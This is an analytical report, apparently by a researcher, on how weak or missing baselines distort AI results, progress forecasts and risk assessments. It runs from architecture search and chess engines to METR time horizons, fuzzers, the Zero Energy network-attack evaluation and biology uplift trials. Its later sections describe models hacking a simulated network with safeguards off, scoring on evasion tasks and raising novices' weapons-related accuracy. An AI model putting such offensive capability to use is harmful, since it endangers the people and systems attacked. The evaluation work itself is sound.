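Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two more may have, and only 14 used a strong baseline. The articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten comparisons with better baselines, which beat the neural network in seven of them. The Fourier neural operator, a widely cited network, had a reported speedup of about 1,000 times, but it was 7 times as fast as a better method at equal accuracy, even though the network ran on a graphics processor and the conventional method on a laptop. Another network, DeepONet, went from 24 times faster than its baseline to 10 times slower.

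McGreivy and Hakim also chose their baselines with hindsight, and they mostly reran simple problems in one or two dimensions with regular shapes, which probably suit conventional methods. But they gave unclear cases the benefit of the doubt and wrote to the researchers behind every article. They received 15 replies, six of which disagreed, about 23 articles, and changed seven of their entries as a result. The 79% figure is therefore probably not far off for this field. It cannot simply be applied to record-setting searches, because the networks in these articles replace a simulation instead of searching for an answer.

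The review also found signs that researchers leave out unflattering comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim sampled 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a type that specialists know to be slower than standard methods at this task. Only 8% mentioned speed relative to standard methods in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform those methods. Part of this gap comes from the sampling, because only the 76 had to contain a speed comparison. McGreivy and Hakim blame bad faith less than a lack of expertise in numerical methods and a system that rewards positive results.

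### Random search in architecture design

Architecture search had the same problem earlier, and its researchers have since done more than most to address it. The first systems used thousands of days of GPU time to design a network. Later systems needed much less computation, and their developers compared them with random search but tried very few random architectures. On a standard text benchmark, they compared ENAS, a leading system, with one random architecture and DARTS with eight.

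In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search the same two days on a graphics processor as DARTS. They also used early stopping, which trains many random architectures briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats. This let them try more than 300 architectures. If one architecture in 100 were good enough, the chance of finding one would be 1% with a single try, 8% with eight, and 95% with 300.

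Their scores are in *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Random search, 8 architectures (DARTS developers' baseline) | 59.4 |
| ENAS, retrained with DARTS's code | 58.6 |
| Random search with early stopping, over 300 architectures | 56.4 |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 |
| Random search with shared weights, first run | 55.5 |
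| Random search with shared weights, second run | 56.5 |
| Best network designed by people | 54.4 |

Most of the apparent advantage of the specialized methods over random search came from giving random search too few tries. Random search with shared weights, which trains one set of weights for all the candidates so that scoring each one takes little compute, beat DARTS in its first run. With new random seeds it lost to both DARTS and the simpler random search, so a single run could have been reported as either a record or a failure. Li and Talwalkar also looked at 12 recent architecture search papers from three leading conferences and could not have exactly reproduced any of them, because half were missing code and the other half were missing random seeds.

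Random search doesn't always do this well. Researchers later built benchmarks with precomputed accuracies for every architecture, so anyone can repeat a search many times with almost no computation. On one of these, with about 423,000 architectures, *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that random search reached 93.66% accuracy after training 2,000 of them, while the best possible was 94.18%. The paper treats this as a large margin for improvement. Lindauer and Hutter consider a benchmark relatively easy if random search comes within about 0.5% of the best, and they ask for harder ones.

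Random sampling takes one random candidate, while random search keeps the best of many. If an average random candidate already scores well, the people who designed the search space deserve much of the credit.

The evidence since then has been mixed. In *Neural Architecture Search in operational context* (2021), random search performed about as well as DARTS on aerial and satellite images. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of 1,000 papers, cites work in which random search did poorly on large search spaces, but still strongly recommends it as a baseline. It also recommends local search, which repeatedly tries every small change to the best architecture so far. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) explains that random search is often competitive on a fixed budget because usually only a few settings matter. If only one of two settings matters, nine tries on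 a 3×3 grid test three values of it, while nine random tries test nine.

### What conferences and competitions required by 2026

Conferences now ask for much of the information a reader needs to judge a comparison, but they rarely require a strong baseline. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, rejects papers submitted without its checklist. The checklist covers how the authors chose their settings, whether they report error bars or similar statistics, how much computing each run and the whole project took, and whether the project used more computing than the paper reports, for example on failed experiments. Answering "no" with a good reason is generally not grounds for rejection. None of the 16 questions covers whether the baseline was strong, equally tuned or given the same budget.

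Some researchers think the checklist already contains too much statistics. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, accepts the single question about error bars from 2021 but criticizes the longer set of questions that replaced it in 2023. Error bars are irrelevant to an exact record, such as a packing that a program can check, but they matter when the authors also claim that their method is better than another.

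NeurIPS requires authors who use a language model as a search heuristic to describe it in their paper. Reviewers will not normally reject a paper for failing to beat work that appeared online after 1 March 2026, although the conference still expects authors to discuss such work and compare against it where feasible. A strong baseline published that spring could therefore appear too late to affect the decision on a paper's main result. NeurIPS also accepts papers whose main contribution is a negative result, but expects the bar for these to be high.

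The main conferences on language processing use a similar checklist, covering the evaluation setup and computing costs. Since EMNLP 2025 they have published each accepted paper's answers with the paper, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). The older *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* asks for the range of settings tried and the exact number of runs, which is the N in the formula for repeated tries. The *NAS checklist*, which grew out of Lindauer and Hutter's recommendations, is unusual in asking directly whether authors compared their method with random search. It offers guidance to authors and reviewers, but following it is not a condition of publication.

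Competitions can enforce conditions for a fair comparison that conferences only ask about. In an architecture search contest at the AutoML 2026 conference, the organizers run every entry on their own machines with datasets that the entrants have never seen (*The competition*, 2026).

McGreivy and Hakim want journals and conferences to treat poor evaluation practice, but not failure to beat a baseline, as grounds for rejecting a paper. They also want authors to explain why their baseline is among the best for the problem, and to ask a specialist if they are unsure.

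## How do missing baselines distort forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters use AI records to predict what later systems will do. When nobody has run a search baseline, they may credit a neural network with gains that came from the problem formulation, the hardware or hand-written algorithms, which makes a forecast too high. They may also assume that later systems will achieve little because ordinary search matched earlier ones, which makes it too low. The best-known measures of AI progress in 2026 compare AI systems with people or older AI systems, and rarely with a search that uses no network.

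### How a record changes a forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a new AI system has broad ability or only searches. Broad ability here means that the system will do well on many problems besides the one in the announcement. The forecaster initially gives broad ability a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4.

The system then sets a record. The forecaster thinks this had a probability of 0.8 if the system has broad ability and 0.1 if it only searches, so the record favors broad ability by 8 to 1. Multiplying the old odds of 1 to 4 by 8 gives 2 to 1, so the chance of broad ability rises to 67%.

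Later, someone matches the record with simulated annealing. The problem was evidently easy to search, so the second probability should have been more like 0.7. The ratio falls to 0.8/0.7, or about 1.1, and the chance of broad ability falls to 22%. Almost all of the rise to 67% depended on the estimate of 0.1, which nobody had tested.

| What the forecaster knows about baselines | Probability of the record without broad ability | Ratio | Chance of broad ability afterwards |
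|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and assumes search would fail | 0.1 | 8 | 67% |
| Nothing, and thinks 0.1 and 0.7 equally likely | 0.4 | 2 | 33% |
| A simple search matched the record | 0.7 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Several strong searches failed | 0.02 | 40 | 91% |

The second row gives the sensible response to a missing baseline, but the forecaster has to notice that the baseline is missing. The last row shows that baselines can also strengthen the case for an AI system.

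The first mistake grows as records accumulate. Three records that each have a ratio of 8 multiply the odds by 512, while three that each have a ratio of 1.1 multiply them by about 1.3. This calculation also assumes that the records are independent, which is doubtful if one system set them all on similar problems.

### Thirty years of chess programs

Chess is a good place to study the first mistake because people can run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent wins about three quarters of the available game points. The best programs for ordinary computers were rated about 2,300 in 1996, and the best today are rated about 3,700. Faster processors, better hand-written search and neural networks could all have contributed.

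Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, tested this on a used computer with a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, which Intel released in 1995. Language models wrote the code. The experiment used Crafty, a strong program from 1996, and Stockfish, the strongest program today.

| Program | Machine | Elo at 1 second per move | Elo at 10 seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
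| Crafty, 1996 version | Pentium Pro | 1999 ± 90 | 2383 ± 77 |
| Crafty, 1996 version | Modern processor | 2614 ± 97 | – |
| Crafty with modern methods | Pentium Pro | 2718 ± 34 | 2974 ± 74 |
| Stockfish, direct port | Pentium Pro | 2496 ± 64 | 2940 ± 76 |
| Stockfish, tuned for the old machine | Pentium Pro | 2846 ± 35 | 3109 ± 79 |

At one second per move, a modern processor added 615 points to the 1996 Crafty, and modern methods added about 720. Carlini concludes that most of the 1,335-point gain came from better programming. But programming's lead over hardware is only about 100 points, roughly the same as the combined margin of error, so an even split would fit the data nearly as well. A direct match gave a clearer result. In 100 games against the 1996 Crafty on modern hardware, a modern engine on the Pentium Pro won 78, drew 17 and lost 5.

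But "better programming" here includes a neural network. One of the methods Carlini added to Crafty is NNUE, a network that scores positions and is small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. *Con l'AI un Pentium del 1996 potrebbe battere Kasparov a scacchi* (Notarianni, 2026) describes the stronger program as a port of Stockfish 17. Stockfish began using such a network by default in August 2020, according to the wiki article *Stockfish NNUE*, so the port probably has one too. Notarianni's claim that much of the progress came from algorithms rather than hardware is therefore right only if "algorithms" includes trained networks.

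*Measuring hardware overhang*, an earlier experiment, comes closer to a baseline without a network because it used Stockfish 8, which has a hand-written evaluation. A follow-up post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives the engine's rating as 3,400 under tournament conditions and about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 desktop. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, was rated just under 2,800. By the same estimate, Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a processor available in 1994. Search with a hand-written evaluation was therefore enough for superhuman chess on an ordinary 1997 computer. Stockfish gained about 100 points when it adopted its network.

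Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, used 480 special chess chips and algorithms that are simple by today's standards. Much of its strength came from computing power, but people took its win as a sign that machines were catching up with human intelligence. A forecaster who extrapolated only from faster hardware would have missed the gains that better programs were about to bring.

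The contributions of hardware and software cannot be fully separated, however. At one second per move, the direct port of Stockfish was about 350 points weaker than the tuned port because its design assumes a modern processor. The Pentium Pro could run these programs in 1996, but nobody could have written them then, because programmers relied on thirty years of faster machines to test their ideas and on modern hardware to train the networks.

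### AlphaEvolve's savings at Google

Forecasters have a particular interest in AI systems that speed up AI development, because such gains could compound. AlphaEvolve provided an early example. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, lists the practical gains that DeepMind reported inside Google:

- 0.7% better use of resources, from a new way of scheduling jobs in data centers
- 1% less training time for Google's Gemini models, from a better way of splitting large matrix multiplications into tiles
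- speedups of 32% and 15% in other parts of Google's computing

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, finds these results impressive but says that DeepMind published too little for a proper evaluation. Outsiders do not have Google's scheduling data or training code, so they cannot run a baseline.

A 1% saving would shorten a 100-day training run by only one day. A forecast depends more on whether such savings will continue, and a baseline would help to answer that. An automatic tuner without a neural network can also try to choose tile sizes. If such a tuner had found the same 1%, the saving would have come mainly from somebody looking for it, and AlphaEvolve's contribution would have been to save engineers' time. If good tuners had failed, there would be more reason to expect better language models to find further savings. Google could run this test, but Davis mentions no such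 comparison in the notes.

Davis also asked DeepMind to publish the problems on which AlphaEvolve had not beaten the old record, along with the human time, attempts and computing behind each result. Later in 2025, Georgiev and colleagues met part of this request with their account of 67 problems. Without such information, a forecaster cannot tell how much effort each record took.

### Commentary that read too much or too little into a record

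Some commentary in 2025 treated AlphaEvolve's records as signs of very broad ability. Davis criticizes a *Nature* news headline that called it a "general-purpose science AI" and an article by the futurist Antoine Tardif that presented it as a step toward artificial general intelligence. Tardif's claim is too vague to check. The headline was too strong, because AlphaEvolve works only on problems whose answers a program can score. Within that limit its range is wide, and it has since improved Ramsey bounds and written game-playing programs.

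AlphaTensor is a clearer test because more time has passed. Its 2022 records could have suggested that it would go on to find many kinds of algorithm. According to Davis, DeepMind conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end because it could not extend the system beyond matrix multiplication. Random walks had matched or beaten most of the results that made AlphaTensor famous, an early hint that those results were little evidence that the system would work on other kinds of problem.

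Some of Davis's own doubts were also soon out of date. On 2 June 2025, Davis pointed out that AlphaEvolve's 4×4 scheme used complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so the scheme's 48 multiplications could require up to 144 for ordinary matrices, compared with Strassen's 49. That same month, Dumas and colleagues converted the scheme to ordinary fractions, which removed the objection. Davis had described the point as uncertain.

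The second mistake is to treat a matched record as evidence against AI. In the example above, the matched record still had a ratio slightly above 1, so it barely changed the forecast. The baseline showed that the problem was easy to search, and results on an easy problem don't show how a system would do on a hard one. They show even less about later systems with a different design. AlphaTensor played a game with a purpose-built network, AlphaEvolve rewrote programs, and OpenAI's model of October 2026 mostly worked from a single prompt.

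Suppose a later system proves a famous theorem, and the probability of this was 0.3 if the system has broad ability but only 0.001 if it doesn't. The proof is 300 times as likely given broad ability, so it should raise a 22% probability of broad ability to about 99%. A forecaster who assumes that some simple search would have matched this result too will barely change their estimate.

In autumn 2026, AI systems proved theorems that conventional search almost certainly could not, so it would have been a mistake to infer from the matrix and packing baselines that AI would add little to mathematics. Optimization changed just as fast. Early in 2026, classical tuning methods tied with an agent running a leading model, and by November a single agent was settling problems that commercial solvers had left open for years. Results that baselines had failed to match, such as AlphaEvolve's sphere arrangement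 in 11 dimensions, gave forecasters more useful early evidence.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the measure that forecasters probably use most, the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model is expected to complete half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take two hours and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

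METR's measure uses a human baseline, which also covers conventional software to some extent. The professionals who attempt the tasks generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. If one of them knows that a standard solver can finish a job in ten minutes, the task counts as short, and an AI system gets little credit for completing it. But the measure misses conventional methods that the person did not think of or could not set up in time. METR does not describe any comparison with a program that uses no neural network. Such a comparison would be most useful for tasks that involve tuning or optimization, which ordinary search can sometimes do well.

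There are also few measured human times for the longest tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January. The enlarged set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. For tasks without reliable measurements, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how errors in the human completion times affect METR's results. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. If the people METR hired were, as a group, slower or faster than typical experts by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The analysis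 could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which might also change the doubling rate.

A constant error changes a forecast fairly little because the trend is so steep. If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach any given horizon by about five months. Errors that vary with task length are more serious. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that horizons measured in human time can double at a steady rate while AI ability improves unevenly.

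A forecast based on this trend can soon look wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the January forecast much too conservative. The error came from extrapolating a trend in a noisy measure, not from missing search baselines.

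*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding tasks estimated to take people far longer and some open-ended ones that call for judgment. Models had to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Conventional search cannot attempt such tasks without a score to aim for, so the natural baseline for them is human performance.

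### Measures of how much AI speeds up research

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report had led many people to expect faster progress, and that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, less than a year away.

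METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration by comparing the company's progress since October 2025 with its own rate from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in computing does not explain it.

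If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then on a simple reading, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. But no team at Anthropic did the same work without AI, so the 80% is a judgment, not a measurement. It also doesn't show how much of AI's contribution was tuning and searching that conventional software could have done. Outsiders cannot work this out either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

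Surveying employees is a poor substitute for a baseline. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a survey of employees' use of the models gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. The problems included the sample size, the wording, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

A randomized experiment avoids that difficulty. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. METR randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

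That figure measures the difference between two AI models. Measuring *uplift*, or how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools already available, would require a third group with no language model. Giving this group ordinary programming tools and an automatic tuner, which is well suited to making programs faster, would show how much the older model was contributing and whether a simple search could have replaced some of that contribution.

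Epoch AI's index also compares AI models with one another on a common scale. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes METR's figures, so it has the same human baseline and the same gap.

| Measure | Comparison | Includes people working without AI? | Includes search without a network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Skilled people's times on the same tasks | Yes, though few measured times for long tasks | No |
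| METR's experiment on uplift | People using an older model | No | No |
| METR's estimate for Anthropic | The company's own earlier rate | No | No |
| Epoch AI's index | Other AI models | No | No |

ARC-AGI-3 does better in this respect, because its scores are relative to human players and its designers also screened the levels with random play.

### The size of the distortion

None of this work measures how much missing baselines have changed anyone's forecast. The example with a 20% starting chance shows that the effect could be large, but its numbers are invented. McGreivy and Hakim found that 79% of the articles they checked used a weak comparison, which shows how common the problem is in one field but not what readers concluded from the articles.

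An experiment could measure how much missing baselines distort forecasts. Researchers could choose recent AI results, some that baselines matched and some that they did not. One group of forecasters would see only the announcements, and another would also see the baseline results. Both groups would then predict what AI systems would achieve on other problems a year later. The difference between their predictions would measure the distortion, and comparing the predictions with the outcomes would show which group was more accurate.

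## How do missing baselines distort assessments of AI risk?

An assessment of AI risk without a good baseline can go wrong in two ways. If evaluators test only what an AI system can do, they may mistake something a free program already does for a new danger. If they compare the system with a tool that only experts can operate, they may miss how much it helps a beginner. Biology trials usually have a control group with internet access, which guards against both mistakes. The best-known tests of hacking ability in 2026 instead compared new AI models with older ones.

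### Uplift and marginal risk

*Marginal risk* applies the idea of uplift to harm. It is the risk with an AI system available minus the risk without it. Suppose 200 groups attempt some kind of attack each year and 2% succeed with existing tools. If a new AI system raises that to 3%, six attacks succeed instead of four, so the marginal risk is two successful attacks a year. A test in which the system completed 90% of the steps would not measure this increase, because it would not show how many steps the groups could already complete.

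Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which deals with models whose weights anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes their method in five steps. An assessor specifies the threat, examines the existing risk, examines the existing defenses, and only then presents evidence of the risk the model adds. The assessor finally judges how hard that added risk is to defend against and states the assumptions.

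Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how much open models add to misuse risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. This does not mean that the added risk was small. They also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps of the analysis.

### What the safety frameworks compare with

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve AI developers with published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities call for stronger safeguards. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) use different baselines, and some have no stated baseline.

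| Threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: developing novel chemical or biological weapons | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Expected progress, and the fastest sustained past progress, without significant help from AI |
| OpenAI: helping novices create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI: speeding up AI research | OpenAI's own researchers in 2024 |
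| OpenAI: cyberattacks | No named baseline |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also refers to uplift. In the 2025 version, the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks depend on whether a model's help adds expected harm on a severe scale, which implies a comparison with what attackers could do without the model.

Fixing the baseline at a particular year prevents small increases from adding up unnoticed. If every new model raises a risk by 10% and evaluators compare each model only with the previous one, each increase looks minor, but after ten models the risk is 2.6 times what it was.

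Anthropic and OpenAI also use "marginal risk" in a second sense, with other companies' AI models as the baseline. For example, Anthropic might argue that releasing a model adds little danger because a competitor's model is just as capable. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

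OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk and announce the change, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions address the problem that every company could use the same argument to relax its safeguards at once.

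### Fuzzers and language models

Software security has a strong baseline that uses no neural network, called a *fuzzer*. It runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes or memory errors. Most modern fuzzers are evolutionary searches. They randomly change existing inputs, keep those that make the program run code no earlier input had reached, and change them further.

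A fuzzer is very fast, and a crash is hard evidence of a flaw. But a fuzzer may have trouble reaching code behind a narrow condition. If the program continues only when four bytes of the input have exact values, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries, which takes five days at 10,000 tries a second. With eight bytes, it takes about 58 million years. Fuzzers have ways around simple conditions like this one, but a language model can read the code and identify what the condition requires. It can also find mistakes in logic that never cause a crash.

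In late 2024, Google's Big Sleep project used a language model to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The team then ran a fuzzer for 150 processor-hours without finding the flaw. That is about six days on one processor core, a small budget for a fuzzer. Earlier fuzzing had also missed the flaw, but the standard setup left out the component that contained it. So part of the model's advantage came from searching more of the code.

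In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Running a faulty line often doesn't expose the fault, because the line may fail only for unusual values.

Counts of flaws are harder to interpret. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Mythos helped find 271 flaws of undisclosed severity in the Firefox browser, and that an earlier Claude model found 22, 14 of them serious. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that some of the earlier model's less serious findings overlapped with what fuzzers usually find, and that others were logic errors fuzzers had missed. The total does not show how many were in each group.

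The risk a model adds depends on how many flaws it finds that a fuzzer misses. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and a model finds eight while a fuzzer finds seven. The model's score is only one higher, but it could have found all three flaws that the fuzzer missed.

DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran the largest public contest in this area, the AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched real software for planted flaws and tried to repair them without human help. Together they found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The winning system, from Team Atlanta, combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional analysis. The contest was therefore good evidence that the combination works, but the headline results include no score for a fuzzer running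 alone on the same budget.

CyberGym, a 2025 benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, tests AI agents only on flaws that fuzzers had already found. Its 1,507 flaws come from a Google service that fuzzes open-source software. Agents receive a description of a flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. The best agent initially triggered about 12% of the flaws, and Mythos later triggered 83%. These scores measure how well agents reproduce known flaws, not whether they can find flaws that fuzzers miss. The MIPLIB test described earlier, by contrast, used only problems that classical solvers had failed to finish.

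### A baseline that only experts can use

A fuzzer is free, but it takes skill to use one. Someone has to write a small program that feeds inputs to the right part of the software, and then decide which crashes matter. A language model can do much of this work for a person who cannot. An evaluator who compares the model with a fuzzer in an expert's hands will miss this effect. In this invented example, ten experts and 1,000 novices each try to find a serious flaw in some program:

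| Group | Number trying | Success with free tools | Success with an AI system | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 | 60% | 63% | 0.3 |
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 49 |

In this example, the AI system raises the number of successful searches from 7 to about 56, nearly all of them by novices. A trial with only experts would miss this increase and suggest that the AI system hardly matters. Testing novices who don't know that a free tool exists would lead to the opposite mistake of crediting the AI system with everything the tool could have done for them.

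The group that matters depends on the threat. OpenAI's biology threshold concerns novices with a basic relevant background, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-funded team that lacks a leading specialist.

### What was Zero Energy compared with?

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In its earlier tests, the institute had planted a weak route for the model to find. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this network had stronger defenses and no planted route. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the costs:

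| Model | Successful runs | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) calls GPT-5.6 Sol "the control model". The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI's models improved within a few months, because all three models faced the same network. It does not measure uplift, because an attacker without Astra could use tools other than Sol. Other possible baselines are a scripted run of conventional attack software, a team of human testers with their usual tools, and a free model whose weights anyone can download. The published accounts describe none of these.

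Conventional attack software would probably have failed. It mostly looks for known weaknesses, and experts had reviewed the network's design. The institute says both Astra models did original security research, which it had not seen in its ranges before. But a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, and that might have helped a simple tool too. A scripted run would take little effort and would settle the question.

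Some press coverage compared the model with humans, saying it solved in five hours what had taken people five months. The five months were the time it took to build the network, as Thesis9 points out, and nobody timed human attackers on it.

Even a large uplift on this network would not translate directly into real attacks, because the institute switched off the models' safeguards and no security staff were watching for intruders. Monitoring could matter a great deal. In a separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded on 100% of vulnerability research tasks, compared with 85% for Sol, but on tasks that tested evasion it scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra also failed against fully hardened targets.

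The free models may be the most useful baseline for policy, because no company can withdraw them or restore their safeguards once people have downloaded them. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that they were six to ten months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Newer results covering models up to February 2026 show narrower gaps. If this continued, restricting a closed model would mainly give defenders a few more months. However, the institute warns that its figures do not predict whether free models will match the more recent jumps by closed models.

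### Cost, speed and scale

Two methods can have the same best result and still pose different risks. Digital Today reports that the AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. A human expert might need about 12 hours. Both get the answer, so a comparison of best results would show no uplift. But at those speeds, 1,000 such tasks would take the expert about six years of full-time work, one copy of the model about a week, and 100 copies less than two hours.

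OpenAI's framework tracks a risk only if it is "net new", meaning that existing tools, such as those available in 2021, would not have let the same kind of attacker cause the same outcome at the same scale and cost. A harm that a few experts could already cause can therefore count as new once it becomes cheap or beginners can cause it too.

A baseline such as a fuzzer can make thousands of tries a second on one processor core, so it may be a greater danger than an AI model for simple flaws that it finds easily. A fair comparison should include the cost of failed runs and people's time on both sides.

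### Control groups in biology trials

Biology has the best-designed comparisons, because researchers can randomly give some people an AI system and others only the internet. In January 2024, OpenAI published an early trial of this kind with 50 people who had biology doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those with only the internet, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

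By May 2025 the differences were larger. In a written planning exercise by Anthropic, people using Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63%, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. The groups were small, and each average was uncertain by about 13 points.

In early 2026, researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio reported that novices with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate on computer-based biology questions as novices with only the internet. The novices with language models also outscored experts with only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

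Laboratory work gave a different result. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. In the AI group, 5.2% (four people) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the control group. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In the pooled data, the AI group was an estimated 1.4 times as successful as the control group, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

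These trials suggest that language models by 2025 greatly improved novices' written answers but may have helped them only a little in the laboratory. Written scores alone would therefore have overstated the danger. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and stronger ones were already available when its results appeared in February 2026. In the computer-based study, the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so people who learned to use the models better might gain more.

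An internet control group also differs from OpenAI's 2021 baseline because search engines now show AI-written answers and many websites contain AI-written text. Unless researchers block these, the control group gets some help from AI, and the measured uplift is too small.

### Should absolute capability be the trigger?

Good comparisons are slow and difficult, so some people prefer to trigger safeguards whenever a model can do something dangerous, regardless of what other tools can do. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold already works this way. A model can meet it, for example, by planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded, without having to wait for a trial with a control group, that it could not rule out that its Astra model met this threshold. It then required its strictest security for work involving Astra and extended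 its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The Zero Energy results, which the AI Security Institute says support the rating, came almost four months later.

Speed matters most when the possible harm is very large and hard to reverse. A trial that takes six months is of little use if models improve substantially every few months. Requiring proof of uplift can also exclude real risks. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework covers only named threats that pass all of its tests, including "net new". The framework would not track a danger that nobody has yet described or measured.

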